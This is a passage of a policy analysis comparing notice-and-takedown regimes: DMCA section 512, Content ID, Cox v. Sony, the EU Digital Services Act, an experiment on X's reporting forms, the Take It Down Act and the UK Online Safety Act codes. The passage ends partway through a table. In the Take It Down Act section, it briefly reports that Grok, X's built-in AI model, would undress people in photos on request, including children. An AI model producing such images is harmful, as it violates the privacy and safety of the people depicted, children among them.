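The Office recommended three changes to the definition. Agreement would have to be substantial rather than unanimous, and only among the industries that a measure directly affects. Those industries could designate an existing technology by broad consensus instead of having to develop one. Congress would also list factors for deciding when a measure costs too much. These changes would help companies that wanted a standard, but service providers could still block one by withholding their agreement. The Office advised against having the government choose the measures, and thought that it lacked the resources and technical expertise to choose them itself. A few commenters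 suggested a milder penalty than loss of the safe harbor, which would make services less afraid of a standard, but nobody offered a concrete proposal. A legislature that leaves the details of a safe harbor to industry probably needs a fallback rule that companies would dislike more than a negotiated one.

### Wrongful notices and missed copies

Notices pass privately between companies, so outsiders know little about how well the procedure works. For its 2020 study, the Copyright Office received tens of thousands of written responses and nine empirical studies, and held public discussions in three cities. It concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew", but it recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change. Many of its criticisms concerned conditions that courts had interpreted in favor of online services.

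Four of the nine studies were surveys by groups representing copyright owners, the largest of which covered 1,362 small creators. People who have struggled with piracy are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the results are better evidence of what their difficulties are than of how common they are. The Office acknowledged that it could not easily quantify many of the problems people described.

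The best-known evidence on wrongful notices comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They reviewed by hand a random sample of the more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive, received over six months. Most of the requests were automated and sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 percent of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, which implies roughly 4.5 million such errors in the full set. Nearly 30 percent raised some question about their validity, a looser category that includes possible fair use.

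The 4 percent figure is more reliable, because a reviewer can see that a link leads to the wrong song, but only a court can settle whether a use was fair. Neither figure necessarily applies to small hosts that read every notice. The Copyright Office cautioned that archives such as Lumen cover only some of the notices that some of the larger services receive. Still, the study suggests that counter-notices are a weak safeguard, because service providers told Urban and her colleagues that users rarely send them, even though automated senders make many mistakes.

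Copyright owners complain that infringing copies reappear after a host removes them. A label may have a song removed from one address and find it at another the next day. Many services and some courts require notices to list the exact web address of every copy, which the Copyright Office thinks may be stricter than Congress intended. Large companies use software to search for copies and send notices in bulk, while an independent musician may have to fill in each site's form by hand.

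No study has compared the amount of infringement with and without section 512, so its effect on piracy is unknown. But the threat of damages seems to get platforms to act on individual complaints. In one experiment, X removed nude images reported as copyright infringement but not those reported as non-consensual nudity.

### Content ID

YouTube handles most copyright claims outside the statutory procedure. Its Content ID system compares each upload with reference files that copyright owners supply. When the system finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect revenue from advertisements on it, or only track its viewership. The uploader can dispute the claim and then appeal, and the owner can send a formal section 512 notice at any point.

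According to the Copyright Office's study, more than 9,000 copyright owners were taking part in Content ID by 2020 and had claimed more than 800 million videos. YouTube's first copyright transparency report lists about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, more than 99 percent of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of the claims and won about 60 percent of those disputes, which amounts to roughly 2.2 million mistaken claims. The true number is higher if some uploaders did not dispute mistaken claims, so the low dispute rate is only weak evidence that the system is accurate.

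Section 512 does not require platforms to run video matching systems. YouTube may have built one out of fear of litigation. Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube for $1 billion in March 2007, and YouTube launched its matching system that October. Nobody yet knew how courts would interpret "red flag" knowledge for a video site, and a company unsure whether the law protects it has reason to do more than the statute requires.

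Business interest explains better than fear of litigation why YouTube kept expanding the system after courts had narrowed the knowledge conditions and Viacom had settled in 2014. Google, YouTube's owner, told Congress that most copyright owners chose to earn money from matched videos rather than block them. YouTube paid these owners $2 billion over the five years to 2020, and it also earns a share of the advertising revenue. That revenue gave YouTube a reason to keep improving a tool that the law did not require, though the lawsuit may have hastened its launch.

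The Copyright Alert System was a voluntary program that earned its operators nothing. In 2011 five large internet access providers agreed with film and music groups to send escalating warnings to subscribers whose connections were used for piracy. The program began in 2013, sent millions of warnings and closed in January 2017. An executive of the Motion Picture Association of America said that it was not set up to deal with "hard-core" repeat infringers. The two programs differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that revenue mattered.

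Content ID mainly benefits large copyright owners. YouTube admits only those with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that its users frequently upload, and the composer Maria Schneider complained to Congress that this shuts out individual artists. But even a large owner, Sony's music company, told the Copyright Office in 2016 that a contractor had found nearly 1.5 million copies of its recordings that Content ID had missed since December 2012. Sony estimated the revenue at stake at $7.7 million.

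### Cox v. Sony

A safe harbor does little for a company that would not be liable without it. The Supreme Court's March 25, 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned this point. Cox, an internet provider, has no uploads to take down, but it still needs a reasonable policy on repeat infringers to use the safe harbor for carriers.

Ochoa recounts that record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers sharing pirated music. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and could end in disconnection. Over those two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The Fourth Circuit had held in an earlier case that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. A jury then awarded the labels $1 billion,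 or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

The labels argued two theories of liability. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could control, and the Fourth Circuit rejected this theory because Cox's subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Contributory liability applies to a company that helps someone else infringe. The court upheld the verdict on that theory because Cox kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

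All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that contributory liability requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Sony argued that Congress would not have required providers to disconnect repeat infringers as a condition of protection if they faced no liability for continuing to serve them. Thomas answered that section 512 creates defenses, not liability. Under section 512(l), a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against its other defenses.

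Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox had not intended to help anyone infringe, but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer "do anything at all", according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends the decision, arguing that lower courts had wrongly treated the conditions for protection as the test for liability.

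The ruling can change whether a provider chooses to qualify for the safe harbor, without any amendment to section 512. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an access provider without the safe harbor has a 10 percent chance each year of a $500 million judgment, and that warning and disconnecting repeat infringers costs $20 million a year. The safe harbor removes $50 million of expected liability a year, so qualifying leaves the provider $30 million better off. If the ruling cuts the chance of a judgment to 1 percent, the safe harbor removes only $5 million, and qualifying leaves the provider $15 million worse off.

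Hosts are in a different position from access providers. The Mass Law Blog argues that a provider now faces no contributory liability unless it actively promotes infringement, even if it ignores takedown notices. But Ochoa points out that a host can also be liable directly, because the files sit on its own servers, or vicariously, and neither requires intent. He expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures because section 512 still protects them from both direct and vicarious liability.

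Lower courts have yet to settle how far *Cox* reaches. Less than two weeks after that decision, the Supreme Court set aside a similar ruling against another access provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could monitor whether services stop complying with section 512 and could make some of its conditions mandatory. Monitoring would also provide rare evidence of what the safe harbor achieved. If access providers stop warning and disconnecting subscribers and infringement on their networks rises, the increase would roughly measure how much harm those precautions had prevented.

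## Reporting buttons in European and American law

A host that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its safe harbor. A woman who reports a nude photograph that her former partner posted has usually had much less leverage, unless she also owns the copyright. Most large platforms have a button for reporting such images, but in the United States Section 230 generally protects a platform that ignores the report. European law now requires every host to offer a reporting mechanism, and since May 2026 American law has required many platforms to offer one for intimate images. The two laws differ in what happens to a company that receives a report.

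### The European duty

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online intermediaries since February 17, 2024. Article 16 requires any service that stores what its users post to let people report material they consider illegal. According to Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, the reporting mechanism must be "easy to access and user-friendly" and must help people send precise, well-supported notices. Hosts must offer this mechanism but earn no immunity by doing so.

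The immunity in Article 6 depends on what the host knows. Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that a host is not liable for what users store on its service if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and is unaware of circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the item or block access to it. Europe has used a knowledge standard for hosts since the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this standard with Section 230, under which a platform usually keeps its protection even after it learns what a user posted.

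Article 16(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, connects the button to the immunity by treating a notice as actual knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". An advertisement for forged passports would meet this test because selling them is obviously illegal. A review that calls a restaurant owner a cheat probably would not, because the host would first have to find out whether he cheats.

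A reporting button creates legal exposure for the company that offers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries 1,000 obviously illegal posts, and that a simple form brings in precise notices about 400 of them while a tiresome form brings in notices about 100. With the simple form, the platform must promptly remove 400 posts or risk lawsuits over them. With the tiresome form, it has to deal with only 100, and it keeps its immunity for the other 900 unless it learns of them in some other way. Article 6 on its own therefore rewards a bad form. Article 16 discourages one, because regulators can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking it.

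The DSA bars residual-harm claims for damages only while the host is unaware of the illegal item. If a host ignores a precise notice about a post that threatens a woman and gives her home address, she can sue over the resulting harm, though national law decides whether she wins. The DSA does not bar tool claims. If a platform removes a user's lawful post, the user can generally use the platform's internal complaint system, take the dispute to an out-of-court body, or sue.

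It is less clear whether a victim could sue because the form itself was unusable. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the DSA, and Article 16(6) requires hosts to decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)* raises the questions of whether the two provisions together might strengthen civil claims against hosts, and whether a host must handle every complaint this way or only those submitted through the official mechanism. A platform that steers people toward a general "I don't like this" button would benefit if the duty covered only official notices.

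### Meta's reporting forms

In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not give users simple ways to report illegal content or to challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Commission found that Meta had added unnecessary steps to reporting and appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that push people away from what they are trying to do. Users who appealed a removal apparently could not add an explanation or evidence.

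PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission thought these practices might make Meta's system for flagging and removing illegal content ineffective. The Commission worked with Ireland's media regulator because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its reporting options and appeals process since the DSA took effect.

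The findings were preliminary, so Meta could examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision or fine. The Commission had opened its case in April 2024 and took almost 18 months to reach this stage. To judge whether a reporting form is easy enough to use, a regulator has to study it, collect evidence and defend its conclusion against a company with excellent lawyers.

Even a good reporting form only brings in content that users notice and report. According to figures Social Media Today published from TikTok's report on illegal hate speech for the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 user reports about 30,128 separate items and reviewed 88.7 percent of the flagged content within 24 hours. TikTok also says that 96.3 percent of the content it removed for breaking its own rules came down before any user reported it. These self-reported figures do not measure how often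 TikTok's decisions were right or how much it missed. User reports may matter more than the 96.3 percent suggests, since they may be the only way to find posts that TikTok's software overlooks.

### A test on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test of a reporting button. Li and colleagues reported the same pictures to X (formerly Twitter) through both its non-consensual nudity form and its copyright form. X's policy prohibited non-consensual nudity.

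They first had an AI model generate nude images of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. The accounts were nearly identical. None had a profile photo, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts on neutral subjects such as cooking and pets and used the same three pornographic hashtags.

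The researchers waited at least ten days in case X found the images by itself. They then reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity, and a week later reported the 25 posts from the other five as copyright infringement. They filed a separate report for each post, posing as the woman in the picture. In every report, they wrote that she did not consent to the posting and asked X to remove the image immediately. In the nudity reports they added that the photo was of her, and in the copyright reports that she owned the copyright, along with the legal statements that a copyright notice requires.

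| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time until removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Accounts that posted them | All 5 temporarily suspended | No action or notice |

The 50 reports were not fully independent, because X handled copyright reports in batches and removed all the images of one woman within minutes of each other. Counting the ten accounts is therefore safer than counting the 50 images. If X had picked five of the ten accounts at random to act against, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five reported for copyright, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

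The test has other weaknesses. X's nudity form, unlike its copyright form, asked for an official ID, which an invented person does not have. If the nudity reports stalled for lack of an ID, the test understates how well X responds to real victims, although X never replied to ask for anything. The posts averaged about eight views, and X may respond faster when an image spreads. All five women were white and looked young, and the study covered a single platform over a few weeks.

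Li and colleagues conclude that X acted on the copyright notices because a federal law backed them, which is the most plausible explanation. X risked large damages if it ignored those notices, but nobody could easily make it pay for ignoring its own nudity policy. People used the two forms to request much the same thing, so a regulator evidently cannot learn much about what happens after someone presses a button from the fact that a platform offers one.

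X removed 100 percent of the images even though probably nobody owned a copyright in them, since an AI model had generated them and American copyright law requires a human author. A system that removes whatever a formally correct notice names helps victims but is also easy to abuse.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy rule. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself, so copyright rarely helps someone filmed by another person. X also gives the user who posted the image the name, email address and street address in the copyright complaint, and that user may be the person she fears. Each report removed only one copy. In the researchers' earlier test of duplicates, X left up a second copy of a reported image even when the same account had posted both.

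### The Take It Down Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, gave reports of intimate images some of the force that copyright notices already had. It makes it a crime to publish such images, including realistic AI-made ones, without consent, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Section 3 gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

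The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not cover email or internet access providers. The person in the image, or someone she authorizes, must send a signed request that identifies the image, states her good-faith belief that it was published without her consent, and includes contact details. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", which is more than X did in the researchers' tests. A cropped or edited copy would probably need a new request.

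Unlike the copyright procedure, the Act has no counter-notice through which the person who posted an image can object to its removal. The platform does not have to tell that person about the removal, and nobody has to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. This spares victims a confrontation with their abusers, but a user whose lawful picture is removed has only the platform's own appeal process, if there is one.

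That user will also find it hard to sue, because section 3(a)(4) protects a platform from "any claim" over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads this as full protection for honest mistakes and expects it to encourage fairly aggressive removal. But the platform must act on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent, so one that automatically deleted every reported post without looking at it might have trouble qualifying for the protection.

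The protection adds little to what platforms already had. The law firm Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* notes that Section 230(c)(2) could already shield a platform that removes such images in good faith. The threat of punishment is a stronger incentive, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

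The Take It Down Act neither bars nor creates residual-harm claims. A woman whose image stays up for a month after a valid request can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives her no right to sue the platform. If she sues under another law, the platform will probably raise Section 230(c)(1) as a defense, which the Act leaves in place. The Act imposes a duty with a narrow protection attached, and having a reporting form does not excuse a platform that misses the deadline.

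Critics worry that platforms will remove legitimate posts to avoid penalties. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 2 percent chance of being valid. If the FTC penalized platforms for every valid request they ignored, leaving the post up would carry an expected penalty of about $1,060. If the FTC caught one such case in a hundred, the expected penalty would be about $11, still more than most single posts are worth to a platform. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, says in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that the short deadline, large fines and immunity create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly concerned about false requests targeting trans people, sex workers who post consensually, and political speech that the administration dislikes.

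### Enforcement since May 2026

The duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the FTC opened a website the same day for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple and Discord, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal and could face penalties if they did not comply immediately.

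The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that companies give each request a report number and send the victim status updates. A numbered, dated report would help a victim prove that a platform missed the deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms that had not responded after 48 hours.

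Indicator reviewed 16 platforms three times between May 12 and May 19, and by the deadline it could find a way to report fake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Bluesky required people to log in before reporting, which is an obstacle for victims who have no account there. Indicator found no option specific to deepfakes inside the Snapchat app. A separate review by a student at Cornell Tech found that paid services, some of which do not specialize in such images, advertise above the platforms' own forms in search results. Indicator did not submit any reports, so its review does not show whether the forms worked.

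Congress did not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject or how long they take. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies on the day of the deadline to add these figures to their transparency reports. Without them, complaints to the FTC are hard to interpret. A thousand complaints about a platform would be alarming if it had received 2,000 valid requests and much less so if it had received a million. And because complaints come from people whose images stayed up, the FTC learns almost nothing from them about lawful images that platforms removed by mistake.

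X's app now lets users report content under the Take It Down Act through an option listed under private or non-consensual content. Qiwei Li, who led the X study, told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that the law might fix the platform failure her team documented. But victims still have to search for images of themselves, document them, send the requests, check the results, and start again when the images appear on another site. Repeating the 2024 test through the new option would show whether X now acts within 48 hours.

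X has also been used to produce such images, as well as distribute them. Around the beginning of 2026, Grok, the AI model built into X, would undress people in photographs on request, including children. According to Techdirt, several people have sued Grok's developer, xAI, over the images. A removal request covers only one published image and its known copies, and an image generator can produce another in seconds. Removal requests also fall short when fake nudes circulate in private groups or disappearing messages, because the victim may never see the image she would have to report.

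### Complaint procedures in American workplaces

Researchers know much more about a similar rule for employers. In June 1998 the Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that employers are liable for sexual harassment by supervisors, but have an affirmative defense if the supervisor did not fire, demote or similarly punish the employee. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided, such as a complaint procedure. This defense covers residual-harm claims, so it is a larger reward than either the DSA or the Take It Down Act gives for a reporting button. The Court meant to require more than a written policy, and Boca Raton could not use the defense because it had never given its policy to the lifeguards, including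 Beth Ann Faragher.

Lauren Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of measures such as grievance procedures, without asking whether they worked, and did so most often when the plaintiffs had little power. The sample ends a year after the two Supreme Court decisions, so it mainly describes how judges treated such procedures before the defense existed. Written opinions also leave out the many cases that settle, including those in which a weak procedure led the employer to pay.

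In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 American companies over 32 years. They reasoned that a program that reduces harassment should increase the number of women managers, since women often quit after being harassed. That number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures and rose after they trained managers to notice trouble and intervene. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the decline to retaliation against women who complain, which surveys suggest is common. They could not show this directly because they did not measure harassment or retaliation inside the companies, and women leave management for other reasons too. Companies also chose when to adopt a procedure, and some may have done so because harassment was already driving women out. Comparing them with other companies and years only partly solves this problem.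 The study also cannot isolate the effect of the legal defense, since many companies had grievance procedures well before 1998.

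## The UK Online Safety Act's codes of practice

Under section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a platform that takes the measures recommended in the official codes of practice counts as having met its main safety duties, even if its users still come to harm. This protects platforms more firmly than a complaint procedure protects an American employer, which must still persuade a court that it took reasonable care.

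The Act's duties apply to search engines and to services where people can see what other users post. They cover illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist material, and legal content that is harmful to children, such as pornography and bullying. Providers must assess the risks on their services and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

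Section 41 requires Ofcom to write codes of practice that describe recommended measures. Ofcom must consult providers, users and representatives of children and victims, among others, and either House of Parliament can then reject the draft within 40 days. The government can order changes on grounds such as national security, but it cannot make Ofcom recommend a particular measure. The duties took effect only when the first codes did, in March 2025 for illegal content and on July 25, 2025 for children's safety.

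If a provider takes all the code measures that apply to its service, Ofcom must treat it as complying with the duty those measures address. Ofcom calls this a "safe harbour" in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*. A provider may choose other measures instead, but it must record what it did, explain how this meets the duty, and pay particular attention to free expression and privacy. Ofcom accepts that some providers would rather use the safe harbor than risk breaking the law.

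Section 49's protection does not cover the duty to assess risks, so a provider that takes every listed measure can still face a penalty for a poor assessment. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log by the law firm Reed Smith, Ofcom provisionally concluded in July 2026 that the risk assessment for a service called Im.ge was inadequate. Section 49 also applies only to duties under the Act, so it does not protect providers from negligence claims over harm that occurs even though they followed a code. If a family sued a platform after a child came to harm, the court would have to take the relevant parts of the code into account, but following the code would not settle the case.

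### Why the codes favor checkable measures

The Act requires each measure in the codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what it involves in practice. Ofcom argues that the safe harbor makes this largely unavoidable, because someone must be able to tell whether a provider has taken a measure.

Suppose a code recommended "effective steps to stop adults grooming children". One provider writes a policy, another redesigns its messaging system, and both say they have followed the code. To decide which provider the safe harbor protects, Ofcom would have to judge whether their steps were effective, a question the safe harbor was supposed to settle in advance. If the code instead recommended blocking strangers' messages to children, Ofcom could check compliance by opening a test account.

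A numerical target, though clear, would conflict with the Act's requirement that measures be proportionate to the risk. If the code required services to halve the number of grooming cases, for example, Ofcom would have to show that the target was reasonable without knowing what a provider would need to do to reach it. Nobody knows how many cases most services have, and Ofcom says it cannot assess the impact of a proposal without knowing what compliance would entail.

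Ofcom's codes include specific measures, such as software that detects known child abuse images, and more general ones, such as setting performance targets and tracking new kinds of illegal harm. Ofcom calls some of the measures outcomes-based. For example, when a search engine knows about illegal content, it should act so that the content disappears from its results or ranks lower. This measure sets an outcome for each item, but not for how much illegal content users find overall. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the codes combine design rules and management rules, with very little that would count as a performance rule.

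### From a risk to a measure: strangers who contact children

Ofcom counts grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, among the most serious online harms. It responded mainly with default settings for children's accounts on high-risk services. Providers should leave children out of friend suggestions, hide their contact lists and location, and block direct messages from accounts the child is not connected to. A child can turn these settings off, but the service should first explain the risks.

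These settings are on by default, and users seem likely to keep them on. Reed Smith reports that when Ofcom studied how teenagers and adults respond to protective default settings on social media, most people kept them.

The first code, however, applied these defaults only to accounts that the provider could already identify as a child's. Suppose a ten-year-old joins a social network that asks for a date of birth but doesn't check it, and she enters one that makes her 20. Her account has none of the protections, so an adult stranger can message her, but Ofcom must treat the provider as complying because it has done everything on the list. This is probably common. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) found that 90 percent of children aged 8 to 12 use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. Some of them use YouTube through supervised accounts, which its rules allow,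 but 45 percent of all children in the age group said they use TikTok.

The online safety minister, Ian Murray, presented a remedy to Parliament on November 16, 2026, in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Under the amended code, a provider should either apply the protections to all users or use "highly effective" age checks to find the accounts that need them. These checks include matching a face to a photo ID and estimating age from a face scan.

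Even with accurate ages, some of the risk remains. Ofcom found that 55 percent of children who play games online at least sometimes play with people they have never met. If a child accepts a friend request from one of those people, the block on strangers' messages no longer applies to that person. The block also doesn't cover strangers who talk to a child through a public livestream. In Ofcom's survey, 27 percent of children aged 8 to 17 said they had livestreamed, though some may have counted other kinds of video. Ofcom's September 2026 audit of livestreaming services found that users could easily overlook or skip safety information, even just before going live, and that reporting took considerable effort. Ofcom says the audit will help it develop the codes.

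Nobody has measured how much grooming remains when services adopt the listed measures. In another Ofcom study, 79 percent of 4,097 children aged 11 to 17 had experienced a potentially uncomfortable form of online contact, and 14 percent had been asked for nude or semi-nude images. Some of those requests may have come from classmates or through services that ignore the code, so the figures show only that the problem is large.

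### The dispute over the safe harbor

The Online Safety Act Network, which brings together civil society groups concerned with the Act, objected to the gap between the risks that Ofcom and providers identify and the measures that Ofcom recommends. A provider could state in its risk assessment that livestreams expose children to strangers, do nothing about that risk because no measure covers it, and still count as compliant. The Network proposed adding a measure for every provider to address all the risks in its assessment, and another for monitoring whether its precautions work.

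Ofcom declined to add a general measure of this kind. It replied that the Act requires only proportionate steps, that Ofcom has to assess the impact of each measure, and that a duty to deal with every risk would not tell providers what they must do to gain protection. Instead, it strengthened the governance measures so that providers have formal reporting and audit processes for the risks that remain after they follow the code. These measures make managers look at those risks but, like the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, do not require managers to reduce them.

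Ofcom's legal argument is fairly strong, but the problem remains in section 49. Under that section, a provider that takes the measures recommended for a duty complies with the whole duty, including the parts that no measure addresses. Parliament could have written a narrower rule, under which following a measure on strangers' messages would count as compliance only for strangers' messages. Providers would keep their certainty about everything on the list, and Ofcom could still act on a serious risk that the list omits. Ofcom cannot make that change itself.

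Critics also feared that companies would drop precautions that go beyond the code. 5Rights' *Holes not fixed*, a response by a children's rights charity to the final illegal content codes, warned that the safe harbor could let companies roll back protections in a "race to the bottom". Several other charities agreed, and so did Airbnb and Booking.com, even though they benefit from the safe harbor as providers of regulated services. Airbnb argued that a very prescriptive code might lead a provider to adopt the recommended measure when it would otherwise have invested in a stronger one.

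Ofcom replied that the safe harbor does not prevent a provider from going further, which is true but does not answer the point about incentives. The codes were not yet in force at the time, so it was only a prediction that providers would drop precautions.

Ofcom and some campaign groups also disagreed about what kinds of measures the codes should contain. The Act requires proportionate systems and processes, and a list of separate tools may leave the system itself unsafe. For example, a service can have block, report and "not interested" buttons while its recommendation software keeps showing a child material about self-harm. 5Rights and other groups wanted more measures that build safety into a service's design, and measures that specify the result. Ofcom answered that its codes already do some of this, citing the default settings for children and a measure under which some providers collect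 safety data when they test changes to their recommendation software. It was less willing to specify results, for the reasons it gave about clarity and impact.

Google and the trade body techUK worried that providers would be worse off if they chose alternatives to the codes' measures. Meta wanted each measure to offer more than one way to qualify for protection. That could preserve certainty while leaving more room for new methods, but Ofcom would have to assess each one.

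Ofcom's best argument may be that the duties could not begin until codes were in force, so a longer consultation on a stricter package would have left users with no enforceable protection in the meantime. Ofcom promised to add measures as evidence accumulated, but some members of Parliament were not satisfied. According to Westminster Brief's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, a motion of regret, which has no legal effect, criticized the children's codes for "significant shortcomings". It cited the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity founded after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, which was not confident that the Act would prevent another death like hers.

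### What Ofcom has added

Ofcom has made the promised additions to its codes, but slowly. Before spring 2025, it said it would propose that services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching software computes a short code from each uploaded image and compares it with the codes of known images, so that a service can block matches. The measure took effect on September 30, 2026, at least 18 months after Ofcom announced its plan. Until then, a service could keep its safe harbor without using hash matching for these images, as long as it took the other listed measures.

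The measure applies to certain higher-risk services and large search engines. Besides installing the software, providers should keep the database current, manage false matches, have people review some of the results, and periodically check whether the technology works. These conditions reduce the chance that a provider gets protection for a tool it neglects. But hash matching finds only images already in a database, so a newly made deepfake goes undetected until someone adds it.

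The amendments that Murray laid before Parliament in November would add several more measures:

- Providers would use hash matching to find known child abuse images, including on pornography services where users post, and known terrorist material.
- They would also use software to find child abuse images that nobody has identified before.
- They would ban users who share such material and keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommendations while moderators assess it.

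Ofcom had also announced the ban before spring 2025. Either House of Parliament can still reject the amendments during the 40 days of scrutiny. Because that period excludes long parliamentary breaks and the codes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, the new measures cannot apply before mid-January 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection software against more kinds of harm.

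The government is also making rules that do not depend on Ofcom's choice of measures. Platforms must now by law remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, much like the American rule, and Ofcom plans to consult on changing its codes to match. Ministers plan to ban children under 16 from social media and expect to publish the first regulations by the end of 2026. An age limit set in law removes some of Ofcom's discretion over how to protect younger teenagers, though it will rely on the same age checks as the codes.

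### Enforcement

Most of the penalties in Reed Smith's log for the summer and fall of 2026 concern pornography sites without adequate age checks. Ofcom fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000 in July and the provider of Xgroovy £730,000 in September. Each fine includes £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information properly. Xgroovy introduced age checks and later blocked British visitors.

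These cases were relatively easy to prove, because anyone can see that a site has no age check. In September Ofcom opened a harder investigation into Aylo, the provider of Pornhub. Since May, Pornhub has had a system that relies on signals from Apple, and Ofcom is examining whether Aylo did enough to confirm that it works. Ofcom can examine this because the standard requires age checks to be "highly effective". Pornhub would probably have met a standard that required only an age check.

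Ofcom also gets services to make changes without a formal investigation. After it raised concerns about Transfer.it, a file-sharing service, the provider redid its risk assessment and installed hash matching for child abuse images. On intimate images, Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several are adopting StopNCII, which lets people create hashes of their own images and share the hashes with platforms. Several others have blocked British users. In October Ofcom opened its first two investigations into services that may not have taken the measure or an alternative. The threat of a penalty seems to lead services to install listed tools, at least when Ofcom contacts them.

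### Age checks and children's exposure to harm

The codes have changed what companies do most visibly on age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. According to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), 77 of the 100 most popular dedicated pornography services had age checks by the end of January, another 7 had blocked British users, and the remaining 16 had done neither.

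Among children aged 8 to 17 with a profile on a popular social media service, the share who recalled being asked to prove their age rose from 41 to 51 percent. Among those who recalled being asked, the share who had faced a check that went beyond stating an age rose from 25 to 43 percent. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 22 percent of children with profiles had faced such a check by January 2026, up from about 10 percent. The true figure could be higher because some services estimate age without telling the child, but Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of those methods. Only 5 percent of children said they had got around an age check.

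The effect on harm is much less encouraging. Ofcom surveyed children aged 11 to 17 before the children's duties began and about four months after, asking what they had seen online in the previous four weeks.

| What children recalled seeing | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
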